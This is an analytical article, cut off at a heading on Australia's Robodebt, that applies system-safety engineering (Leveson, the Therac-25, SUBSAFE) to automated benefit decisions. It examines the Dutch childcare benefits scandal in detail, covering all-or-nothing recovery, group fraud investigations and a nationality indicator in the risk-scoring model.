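# System safety for automated decisions in public benefits: expert oversight and the lessons of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

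## Automated benefit decisions and the idea of system safety

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or shapes one by calculating, matching, scoring or classifying. Governments use such systems to work out child benefit, compare records between agencies, pick claimants for investigation and set levels of care. System safety is an engineering discipline that developed around aircraft and other hazardous technology. Its engineers treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, and look for dangers before anyone gets hurt. Until recently, the two fields had little contact. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) argued that public bodies should learn from system safety, and pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families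 of fraud.

### What the software does

Rule-based calculation is the simplest kind of automation. Programmers write the law's conditions into code, and the code calculates the amount. Dutch child benefit works this way, as Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe in *Automated Discretion*. A municipality registers a birth, and the record passes to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014, the scheme had just under two million claimants, and the computer made 77% of the decisions with no official involved. Officials handled cases with a fraud flag or a foreign element, such as a birth abroad. The amount changes automatically when the child turns 6 or 12, and the parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

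Data matching compares records that different bodies hold for different purposes. The Dutch System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let benefit agencies, municipalities and the tax administration pool their files to look for fraud. Privacy law barred them from directly linking their files on a large scale with those of private organisations such as waterworks or car rental agencies. A national information agency therefore linked and encrypted the files, then decrypted only the results that pointed to a heightened risk. The social affairs ministry assessed those results and reported back to the body that had requested the search. A court in The Hague ruled the system and its legislation unlawful in 2020.

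A risk-scoring model ranks people or claims by predicted likelihood of error or fraud, to choose which to check. The Dutch authorities used one on childcare benefit claims. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk-scoring tool that is easier to follow, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in child protection in Pennsylvania. The tool scores each family from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each item in a family's record a weight that an auditor can read.

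Needs classification sorts people by how much help they should get. Australia introduced automated classification of jobseekers while also contracting out employment services. Research cited by Zouridis and colleagues found that income support there became less tailored to individuals as a result.

Language-model assistants are a newer kind of tool, which a caseworker might use to look up a rule, summarise a file or draft a letter. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which served business owners rather than caseworkers, told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city had built it on outside companies' models and, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, had not tested it enough on the local rules it was supposed to explain. A caseworker's assistant could make the same kind of mistake, and an official who passed on its answer would give it the agency's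 authority.

### From the clerk's desk to the design office

Officials used to do most of this work case by case. In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real latitude in granting benefits or imposing penalties. He argued that their habits and shortcuts are the policy, whatever the legislature may have intended.

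In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how computers changed officials' discretion, using Dutch student grants as one of two cases. Grant officials once knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could also pay for university.

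The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. But to automate one step, it had to standardise the step before it, which left officials less and less room for judgment. By the early 1980s officials were pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail. From then on clerks typed in forms, and a case reached a human assessor only if the student lodged a formal objection. Later the students entered the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear as well.

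Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the last stage a system-level bureaucracy, in which designers settle the outcome for each type of case before any actual case arrives. They decide what vague terms mean, which data count and which databases to connect. This is a kind of lawmaking, and it can go wrong. The designers of the student grant software, for example, interpreted the travel expenses rules in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

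The change did a lot of good. People no longer lose grants for owning a car or a needle. Research cited by Bovens and Zouridis found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software supported them fully. Most of the remaining errors arose where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. That finding matters for anyone buying an assistant for caseworkers today.

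Automation also made decisions more rigid. In Bovens and Zouridis's other case, traffic fines, a prosecutor could once reduce a fine if a driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. After the 1990 reform, neither the law nor the organisation left room for that. Bovens and Zouridis proposed giving the public access to the decision rules and adding hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules when the result would be plainly unjust.

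Access to the decision rules depends on somebody being able to find them. In a later study of child benefit and income tax, Zouridis and colleagues found applications so old and so often extended that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Errors were also hard to undo, because once a decision was stored as a code in the database, staff sometimes could not delete it and could only add a note that it was wrong.

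### Losses, hazards and constraints

A claimant in these stories can suffer even if neither the designers nor the clerks were careless. System safety has terms for describing such cases. A *sociotechnical system* is the software together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. A *loss* is an outcome that those affected find unacceptable, such as an entitled family losing its income. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions.

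If an agency stops a family's payments as soon as a data match suggests undeclared income, and asks for an explanation only afterwards, it puts the family in a hazardous state. Whether a loss follows depends on the family's savings, when the rent is due and whether the letter arrives. The agency has little control over these factors, but it does control whether it asks before stopping the payments. The definition of a hazard is meant to focus attention on conditions like this, which designers can change.

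A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must always meet to prevent a hazard. In the example, one constraint might be that no payment stops until an official has heard from the family. A *control structure* is a map of who or what controls each process, through which actions, and with what feedback. Parliament controls the ministry through law and money, the ministry controls the agency through targets, and the agency controls payments through its staff and software. Appeals, complaints and error counts should pass back up through these levels as feedback.

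Dobbe, following the American engineer Nancy Leveson, lists what a controller needs to keep a process safe: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe what happened, and a model of the process. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. For example, an agency that treats every unreturned form as proof that an entitlement has ended has a poor model, because a family that has just moved may not have received the form.

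Engineers call safety an *emergent* property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a property is simple to describe for the whole system but hopelessly complicated for its parts. Safety comes from how the parts interact, so a system can do harm even when every part meets its specification.

The Wajong is a Dutch disability benefit for young people. According to a TU Delft profile of Dobbe, he and a master's student found that Wajong claimants are especially at risk when one organisation, such as the tax administration, changes its algorithm without checking how the change affects benefits that another organisation runs. This can happen even when each agency's software is correct by that agency's own standards. Kroll and colleagues give an American example, a model that selected patients for extra care using past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill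 they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, but they had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the mistake.

### The Therac-25

The standard engineering example is the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it massively overdosed six people, causing deaths and serious injuries. Earlier accounts blamed only a software error. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) considered that explanation misleading and even dangerous.

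Leveson and Turner's best evidence was the machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, which contained the same software error that figured in the deaths at Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that did not depend on the software, and these limited what the error could do. For the new model, the makers removed many of the interlocks and, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* recounts, left safe operation almost entirely to the software. An error that had been tolerable in the Therac-20 therefore became lethal. They concluded that safety is a property of the system in which the software runs.

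The Therac-25's code contained mistakes, so it is an imperfect example of harm without a broken part. Leveson and Turner say this was unusual, because in most computer-related accidents the software met its specification, and the specification was wrong or incomplete. Leveson (2017) repeated the point in *The Therac-25* after thirty years of accident reports. Even with the Therac-25, fixing each flaw as it turned up did not make the machine safe. A numerical risk assessment had made people complacent, and the users found the problems and pushed a slow manufacturer to respond.

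### From accident research to Leveson's lessons

Safety thinking began in factories, where owners and machine builders blamed injured workers for misuse. By 1915 a handbook was recommending machines that a worker could not operate without first taking the safe step. Later researchers moved from machines to organisations. Barry Turner wrote in 1978 that disasters incubate over long periods. Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that failure is "normal" in complex systems, meaning that it is one of the things the system can do. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle showed that engineers and managers gradually came to accept a known defect. In the 1990s, Jens Rasmussen described how organisations drift toward danger under pressure to cut costs, and argued that the drift is predictable enough to manage.

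Leveson turned this tradition into a working method for software-heavy systems, mainly in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Dobbe took seven lessons from the book and restated them for AI.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe draws from it for AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including where the data come from and who uses the output |
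| Chains of events explain complex accidents badly | Set constraints on software, people and institutions, and give someone the job of enforcing each |
| Probabilities are often a poor way to express risk | Write down what each controller must aim at, do, observe and know |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings | Keep the mental models of designers, operators and affected people in line |
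| Reliable software can still be unsafe | Bring suppliers, contracts and cloud platforms into the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift toward higher risk | Use audits, incident investigations and reporting channels to catch the drift |
| Blame works against safety | Build an organisation in which people can report trouble |

The lesson about software rests on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. A bridge builder is limited by the strength of steel, but a programmer is limited only by human understanding, so software keeps growing until nobody knows what it should or should not do. The untraceable rules of Dutch child benefit look very much like an example of this problem.

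System safety has its strongest record in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which began after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. Until then the navy had lost a submarine every three years on average. Leveson wrote in 2017 that it had lost no SUBSAFE boats since. Kroll and colleagues count one, the *Scorpion*, which sank after the navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea. On either count, losses fell sharply. But a navy owns the whole system and knows when a submarine is lost, whereas a benefit agency shares its data with a dozen other bodies and may never hear from the people it wrongly turned away. Dobbe concedes that the methods don't transfer straightforwardly to AI.

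### Whose knowledge oversight needs

If harm comes from interactions, no single profession will foresee all of it. Caseworkers know which facts the form has no box for. They also know where daily practice has departed from the written procedure, often for good reason, as Rasmussen observed of operators in general. Lawyers would be best placed to catch a misreading like the one in the student grant software.

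Statisticians examine the choice of what to predict and look for rules that seem neutral but aren't. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that denies benefits to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule is short and easy to understand, yet it may exclude women who took maternity leave. Safety engineers trace effects from one agency to the next, which no agency was doing in the Wajong case.

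System-level agencies already rely on citizens to spot errors in their own data, though Zouridis and colleagues note that the route to a correction doesn't always work. Bovens and Zouridis suggested panels of clients to help refine the software. Dobbe goes further and wants vulnerable people to take part when an organisation designs the system and its controls. Claimants have very little influence over a system if they are consulted only once it is finished. Yet a study of American AI companies, cited by Kroll and colleagues, found that outside participation mostly started late, served commercial ends and rarely reached people who were affected without being users.

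### How much can testing the model achieve?

Most research called AI safety focuses on the model, by training it to behave, testing it for bad outputs and filtering what it produces. Dobbe (2025) objected to this emphasis in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. The report, a survey by 96 experts, defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argued that this defines reliability, which can be tested in a model on its own, whereas safety depends on where the model is used and who acts on its outputs.

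Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for safety. A highly accurate face recognition system can be a very effective tool for persecuting a minority. Pilots rely on weather forecasts that are often wrong, but they fly safely because they get live measurements and have trained for surprises. Dobbe concludes from this, and from how little anyone understands the inner workings of large models, that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that simpler models will often be the better choice where safety is at stake.

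The argument does not fully support that last step. If an unreliable forecast can be part of a safe flight, an inscrutable language model can in principle be part of a safe benefit office, provided that someone has limited the consequences of its mistakes. Dobbe partly accepts this by suggesting that developers either find acceptable ways to live with unsafe outputs or reconsider using the model at all.

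Kroll and colleagues use the history of disasters to make a similar case. The "AUC" in their title stands for area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model separates one group of cases from another, such as fraudulent claims from honest ones. They argue that a high score is little evidence of whether a system will hurt people, and no evidence of whether managers will heed a bad test result. They see the same weakness in benchmarks, model documentation and "human in the loop" rules when organisations adopt these as stand-alone fixes. A "human in the loop" rule can shift the blame to a nurse or caseworker who had no real means of catching the error.

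There is also a good case for attending to the technical details, and Kroll and colleagues accept much of it. They call sound components necessary for responsible design and say explicitly that they do not dismiss technical work. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the type of model determines what an overseer can do. An auditor can read the weights in the Allegheny tool, but with a deep neural network the auditor can only feed in cases and observe the outputs, and a claimant who wants a reason for a decision will get an approximation. Experts on context often miss this. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 31% opened with the dangers of one type of system and then studied another, while 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they had studied could support. A constraint against wrongful accusations is also hard to enforce if nobody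 has measured how often the model flags innocent people.

The two sides agree on more than the title of Dobbe's paper suggests. Both accept that someone must test the model and that passing a test does not show the system is safe. The International AI Safety Report called for system safety approaches, as Dobbe acknowledges, though its executive summary left them out. The remaining disagreement is about where to start and who is in charge. Dobbe wants safety requirements to begin with the setting where people will use the system and work down to the model, and Kroll and colleagues want experts other than the developers to have authority over the result. A company that sells a general-purpose model can hardly start from the setting, because it doesn't know what its customers will do with the model. A benefit agency is better placed to do so, because it knows the law it applies, roughly who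 its claimants are, and what happens to a family when the money stops.

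## What happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal centred on Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration. Since 2005 it has handled four income-related allowances, one of which covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It decides claims, pays them and reclaims overpayments. It answers to the finance ministry, but the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the conditions, the amounts and the budget.

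Much of what the public knows about who made which decisions comes from *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the inquiry report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

### An allowance paid in advance

Parents apply before they know exactly what they will earn or how much childcare they will use that year. The benefits office pays an advance based on the figures they give, works out the final amount after the year ends, and reclaims any overpayment. By then the parents have usually spent the money on childcare.

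The state pays between a third and 96% of the cost of childcare, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a human rights analysis of the scandal. Poorer parents get the higher percentages. For €10,000 of childcare, the poorest parents could receive €9,600 and the richest €3,330, so the parents least able to repay would owe the most if the state demanded all of it back. Mistakes were also more likely than with the other allowances, because the childcare allowance had more conditions and its amount depended on more variables.

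The government introduced the allowances in a hurry. Until 2011 the benefits office had inadequate software and could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. This left honest parents unsure how much of the money they could keep and gave fraudsters an opportunity.

The law also had no general hardship clause. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for disputes over these allowances, recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had so many payments to make that it would have to process them mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt this. Members of parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

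### All or nothing

In 2009 the benefits office asked the state attorney, the government's lawyer, whether it could cancel the whole allowance of parents who had not paid their own contribution, the share of the costs that the state does not cover. The attorney replied that the office could set the allowance lower, that it had to assess each case individually, and that the law left room for some form of proportional award. The strict reading, under which the whole allowance was cancelled, was arguable, and the office chose it because it regarded these parents as fraudsters.

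Suppose a parent has childcare costs of €10,000, receives an allowance of €9,000, and must pay the remaining €1,000. Some years later, the office asks for proof, and the parent can show payment of only €900 of that €1,000. Under the strict rule, the parent has failed a condition of the allowance and is entitled to nothing for the whole year, so the office reclaims €9,000.

Under a proportional rule, the office would accept €9,900 of the costs, which is the €9,000 from the allowance plus the €900 that the parent can prove. The allowance covers 90% of costs, and 90% of €9,900 is €8,910, so the parent would owe €90.

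The same gap of €100 therefore costs a hundred times as much under the strict rule. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, at first preferred a third solution in 2012, when the office was pursuing clients of a childminding agency called De Appelbloesem. He wanted the parents to pay only the missing contribution, which was €100 in the example. But on 19 December 2012, the Council of State upheld full recovery in a similar dispute. Weekers's officials advised him that the law now left no other option, and he gave way.

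The Tweede Kamer committee found no evidence in the bill or the debates on it that the legislature had deliberately chosen all-or-nothing recovery. The benefits office chose it, sought confirmation from the courts, and then treated its victories as proof that it had no alternative. It went on to apply the rule to administrative faults such as a missing signature, and the judges accepted that as well. They held that they did not have to test the results against the principle of proportionality, which requires a burden to be reasonable in relation to its purpose.

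Officials tried to soften the rule. In late 2014 the Tax Administration proposed to Social Affairs that it reclaim only the unpaid contribution. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported the idea and offered to take it up with the social affairs minister if the officials could not agree. They did not agree, but nobody reminded Wiebes and he forgot to raise it. In system safety terms, one ministry controlled the rule while the other saw its effects, and the connection between them depended on a politician remembering to follow up.

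The Council of State abandoned its position on 23 October 2019. Two weeks earlier, the state secretaries at the two ministries had decided to work out a proportional calculation, and the cabinet introduced it on 25 December.

### The crackdown of 2013

Coalition agreements in 2010 and 2012 promised tougher action against fraud, and the 2010 agreement also cut the Tax Administration's budget. In the spring of 2013, the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect allowances. The gang had claimed housing and healthcare allowances rather than childcare money, but the government tightened its supervision of all allowances.

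Weekers and two senior officials went to the benefits office to tell the staff they had had enough. Weekers also told parliament that the office would check more claims before paying, so honest citizens might have to wait longer for their money. The newer software allowed the office to make these checks on a larger scale.

The finance ministry gave the office €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup that sum every year by paying out less in unjustified allowances. Managers used this target to guide the office's work until 2019. Amnesty International argues that it created a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were right. The target alone doesn't prove this, since an office can also save money by catching honest mistakes before it pays. But if reclaimed sums counted as savings, the parent in the example would have added €9,000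 toward the target under the strict rule and €90 under a fair one.

From June 2013, Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a government-wide committee of ministers on fraud. The committee never discussed the benefits office's methods. At the end of the year, it told parliament that fraud differed from mistakes and that the government should act proportionately, but the office's campaign was already well under way. Rutte later conceded under oath that the committee's emphasis on toughness may have made officials feel they could cross lines.

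### Parents investigated in groups

In the summer of 2013, the Tax Administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a joint team to catch "facilitators", people who organise fraud on a large scale. Childcare centres and childminding agencies were among its main targets. When the team suspected a centre or agency, the benefits office could stop the allowances of all its clients, sometimes mid-year, before looking at any individual parent.

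The parents then had to prove to officials that they were entitled to the allowance, and the team's weekly reports suggest that the officials thought they were unlikely to succeed. One missing document could cost a family several years of allowance.

Officials spoke of an 80/20 approach, meaning that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong and 20% were not. The Tweede Kamer committee found no figures to support this estimate. Even if it had been right, the office would have been knowingly cutting off the one family in five that was entitled to the benefit. In 2015 the Tax Administration's leaders noted that they should raise this "dilemma" with the politicians. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no trace of what they had done about it.

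The Tax Administration's director-general testified that parents were supposed to have a chance to get wrong decisions corrected. In practice, the office didn't explain its decisions clearly, took far too long to handle objections, and did not have them reviewed independently of the official who made the first assessment.

The best-known group investigation is CAF 11, which concerned parents who used a single childminding agency. The team consulted fiscal investigators and prosecutors and concluded that the agency had not committed fraud, but the benefits office still pursued the parents.

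In late 2013, Social Affairs started a similar project to push badly performing childminding agencies out of the market. One of its methods was to stop the allowances of parents with faulty paperwork, so that the agency would lose its income. The proposal called these people "fraudulent parents". It also noted that most agencies and parents had something wrong with their contracts or timesheets, which meant the term covered most of the agencies' customers.

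Nationality also played a part in these investigations. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined this in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. After a tip about an agency, investigators would request data on everyone involved, including first and second nationalities, because they thought a homogeneous group might point to organised fraud. In July 2013 an employee also ordered monthly counts of all applicants by nationality, to see whether any group had become unusually active.

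In January 2014 investigators retrieved the records of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare allowance since the start of 2013. The original tip had concerned false deductions for charitable gifts on the income tax returns of between 120 and 150 people, and the data protection authority could not work out why it had led to such a large search. The investigators found no clear link with nationality.

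Amnesty International writes that the tip led to an investigation of all 6,047. The Tax Administration maintained that it did nothing beyond the search, and the authority could neither confirm nor rule this out. A month later, investigators retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants. This time they did go further, marking 246 of them as risky and deciding to write to them.

### The label that barred payment plans

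A parent who owed money could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The Tax Administration would set a monthly sum the household could afford. After two years it stopped collecting the rest, although for three more years it could deduct the debt from allowances and tax refunds. A parent who owed €9,000 and could afford €50 a month would have paid €1,200 after two years.

The Tax Administration refused a parent such a plan if it thought the debt had arisen through intent or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for €9,000 comes to €375 a month. If the parent fell behind, the Tax Administration could seize a car or force the sale of a home, and in principle collection had no end date. Debt counselling services could turn the parent away because of the "intent or gross negligence" label.

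Officials rejected about two-thirds of all requests for a plan on this ground, often without a second assessor. A common reason was that the parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

The government later estimated that between 25,000 and 35,000 people had received the label from 2012 to 2019. In a sample of cases, it judged 94% of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020. It counted a label as unjustified if intent or gross negligence was not evident, if officials had not properly recorded the reason, or if they had not properly explained the decision to the parent. A parent whose label was judged unjustified could therefore still have made a mistake.

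An internal memo of February 2016 proposed giving the label automatically, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000. This would have quickly cleared 7,000 requests for payment plans. The Tweede Kamer committee reported that it was still unknown at the end of 2020 whether the proposal had been adopted. Amnesty International cites the committee for the €3,000 figure but describes the threshold as the office's actual practice. Officials did use some threshold, because a later briefing gave it as a reason the label fell mostly on people with childcare debts, which tended to be large.

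### How the risk-scoring model worked

The benefits office began using its risk-scoring model in 2013, the year of the crackdown. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reconstructed how the model worked from interviews, training results and eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019.

Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. It scored new claims and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each round of training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator. The software then added up the points for each claim, and a claim needed points on several indicators to reach a high score.

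The highest-scoring claims went to an official for manual review. Accounts of the cut-off differ. An employee told the data protection authority that reviewers received the hundred claims with the highest scores, apparently each month. The benefits office had told the national ombudsman that reviewers checked, in principle, every claim above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring of the rest. If the employee was right, about 1,200 claims a year went to manual review, in a scheme with some 583,000 households.

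Reviewers knew that the software had picked a claim but could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they had to look for a fault. If a reviewer had known that distance was the problem, they might have settled it by checking a map and asking where the parent worked.

Meanwhile the office could hold back the payment, and it usually asked the parent for documents. If the reviewer accepted the claim in whole or in part, the office released the money along with any arrears. The office's director said the model was meant to catch errors at this early stage and spare parents a large repayment later, which was a sensible aim for a scheme that paid in advance.

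The model's scorecards suggest that it was more ordinary than Amnesty's description of a black box whose self-learning algorithm could change its own workings without a programmer's instructions. Staff retrained the model from time to time, and the office could print out each version's list of points, much like the weights in the Allegheny tool. Reviewers and parents were not told how it worked. A model trained on past corrections also reproduces the standard that officials used to make them. If officials had counted a missing signature as an incorrect claim, the model would have learned to find people who forget to sign.

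One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the Tax Administration said it had been used since 2013. On the May 2018 scorecard, non-Dutch citizenship added 8 points, as did a missing or unknown entry, while Dutch citizenship took off 1. Non-Dutch citizenship alone could not send a claim to review, but it made review more likely.

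The indicator had some legal relevance, because foreigners qualify for the allowance only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model did not include residence permits or, for EU citizens, municipal registration. The authority pointed out that an indicator combining these facts with nationality would have been a better guide to entitlement and less discriminatory. Staff dropped the citizenship indicator in 2018 after retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

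The authority concluded that the office had discriminated by nationality in both the model and its group investigations. In July 2017, the Tax Administration had denied using nationality to select people for checks, and it corrected this only in April 2019. It was later fined €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, according to the Dutch IT publication Computable.

Sources disagree on whether this was also racial discrimination. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found too little evidence that the office had meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would. Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality is a component of ethnicity. The government replied that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty rightly rejected this argument.

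Amnesty's evidence of prejudice is more convincing for the officials than for the software. It reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" and picked them out by hand. People from the Dutch Caribbean generally hold Dutch citizenship, so the citizenship indicator would have lowered their risk scores.

The data protection authority found that the algorithm never used a second nationality as an input and treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Bouwmeester (2023) nevertheless writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that it disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. Other indicators could still have put dual nationals at a disadvantage, but the documented searches for second nationalities took place in the group investigations.

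### Debts, broken homes and children in care

The estimated 26,000 false accusations date from 2012 to 2018, according to Bouwmeester. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some faced fines of up to 100% of the alleged fraud. According to Amnesty, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021. This figure is larger because it counts self-reported victims. People with an immigrant background and people on low incomes suffered disproportionately.

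The debts are the easiest harm to attribute to the tax office, because it imposed them. Evictions are almost as easy to attribute, since a family that pays the office €375 a month may not be able to pay the rent. Amnesty also describes lost jobs, illness, stress and divorce, drawing largely on press interviews with parents. The interviews are good evidence of what happened to those families, but they don't establish how many of the divorces would have happened anyway.

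This problem is greatest with children in care. The authorities placed 1,115 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020, according to Statistics Netherlands. The figure does not show that the scandal caused these placements, as many people assumed, because the large allowances, and so the large debts, went to low-income families, who come into contact with child protection services more often in any case. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar families outside the scandal and found no sign that the scandal had, on average, made child protection measures more likely. The debt may still have been decisive for some families.

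### From the ombudsman's report to the fall of the government

The national ombudsman described the treatment of the CAF 11 parents in August 2017 and recommended compensation. The benefits office had already set aside an internal legal memo that gave the same advice. Weeks later, Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessary harm. He called this answer idiotic when the parliamentary committee asked him about it in 2020.

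The next state secretary, Menno Snel, believed until 2019 that CAF 11 was an isolated case. That year, questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led officials to re-examine the files. On 4 June Snel learned that the office had never had good grounds for treating the parents as potential fraudsters. Evidence of similar cases followed over the summer, but Snel let forced collection continue in those cases until parliament intervened in November. That month an advisory committee concluded that the office had shown institutional bias in CAF 11. By the end of the year, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation.

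The Tweede Kamer committee published its findings on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law and that parents hadn't stood a chance for years. It found that parliament and the cabinet had passed a law that left no room for individual circumstances. The benefits office had run the allowance as a mass process and branded parents as deliberate frauds. The administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals. Ministers had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information, and had often received poor information themselves.

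Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The operation to compensate the parents proved to be a long and troubled undertaking of its own.

A second parliamentary inquiry, with a wider remit, covered the government's fraud policy and its services to the public, including other benefits. It published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), on 26 February 2024. The inquiry concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all been blind in this way and had ruined people's lives, and warned that this could happen again.

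### Did an algorithm cause it?

Amnesty, which wrote a whole report on the risk-detection algorithm, calls it "a small but important" part of the scandal and does not claim that it caused all the harm. Other accounts are often less careful and attribute the false fraud accusations against thousands of parents to an algorithm. Bouwmeester, whose article is mainly about parliament and the courts, describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm".

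The harm reached parents by several routes, and they could combine.

| Route | In use | How officials came to choose the parents | What the parents stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring model | From 2013 | A high score on a new or changed claim | Prompt payment, and more if the reviewer found a fault |
| Group investigation | Before 2013, then on a larger scale under the CAF | A tip about their childcare centre or agency | The current allowance, and often those of earlier years |
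| All-or-nothing rule | From 2009 to 2019 | Any fault that a check turned up | The whole year's allowance |
| Intent or gross negligence | Until late 2019 | A large debt and an official's judgment | An affordable way to repay |

Judging by the dates, the model was probably not the main cause. The benefits office had adopted the all-or-nothing rule four years before it had the model, and the Council of State had approved full recovery by the end of 2012. The CAF's cases began with tips from municipal health services, the police or other tax departments. According to the Tax Administration, investigators occasionally looked up parents' risk scores but did not use them to choose cases. The model also scored claims that the office was about to pay, whereas the ruinous demands were for money that parents had already spent.

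A better argument for the algorithm's importance is that it helped choose who would lose the allowance. If most parents had something wrong in their paperwork, as the Social Affairs proposal assumed, and could lose the whole allowance for any fault, then choosing whom to check in effect meant choosing who would lose it. The model made that choice partly by citizenship, and it gave the reviewer no reason that the parent could dispute. On this reading, the danger came from the combination of the model and the harsh rule, which is how accidents happen according to system safety.

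The official reports do not establish how often this occurred. The 2020 parliamentary committee said little about the model, but this is weak evidence that the model did little damage, because parliament had excluded risk profiles and blacklists, including the Tax Administration's database of fraud signals, from the committee's assignment. The data protection authority examined the use of nationality and did not try to count how many ruined families had first come to the office's notice through a risk score.

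The rule requiring full recovery, the courts' approval of it and the group investigations explain much more of the financial ruin than the model does. Without the model, the clients of De Appelbloesem would still have faced full recovery, and the CAF 11 parents would still have lost their allowances overnight. If the model had been used with a proportional rule, a non-Dutch parent would still have suffered discrimination and might have waited weeks for the money, a real harm to a family with rent to pay. But the parent who was €100 short would have owed €90.

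Software in a broader sense played a larger part in the scandal than the model did. The cabinet refused a hardship clause because it wanted the benefits office to work like a machine, and for six years the office's computers could not check parents' claims before paying them. None of this involved machine learning, so a ban on self-learning algorithms in decisions that affect people's rights, which Amnesty International recommends, would have removed the model but left the payment system, the strict rule and the investigators' spreadsheets in place.

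## Deciding whether a decision may be automated

Whether software should make a decision depends largely on the decision itself, so an agency can do much of the assessment before it writes any code. Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a simple division. Yet *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to raise 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, none of which had a sound legal basis.

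Five questions cover most of what went wrong in Australia. One answer from the middle column is enough to stop a project.

| Question | Stop the project if | Automate only part of it if |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data measure what the law asks about? | They cover a different period, person or quantity | They fit an identifiable group of people |
| Is there legal authority? | The law rules out the method, or nobody has given final legal advice on it | The law allows the calculation but leaves a later step, such as a penalty, to an official |
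| Does the rule leave room for judgement? | Software alone would settle someone's intent or needs | Some conditions are arithmetic and others are not |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The agency would treat silence as proof | The data justify a question but not yet a decision |
| What happens to someone the designers did not foresee? | The person has no way out before the harm occurs | Staff can take over unusual cases while payments continue |

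### How Robodebt worked

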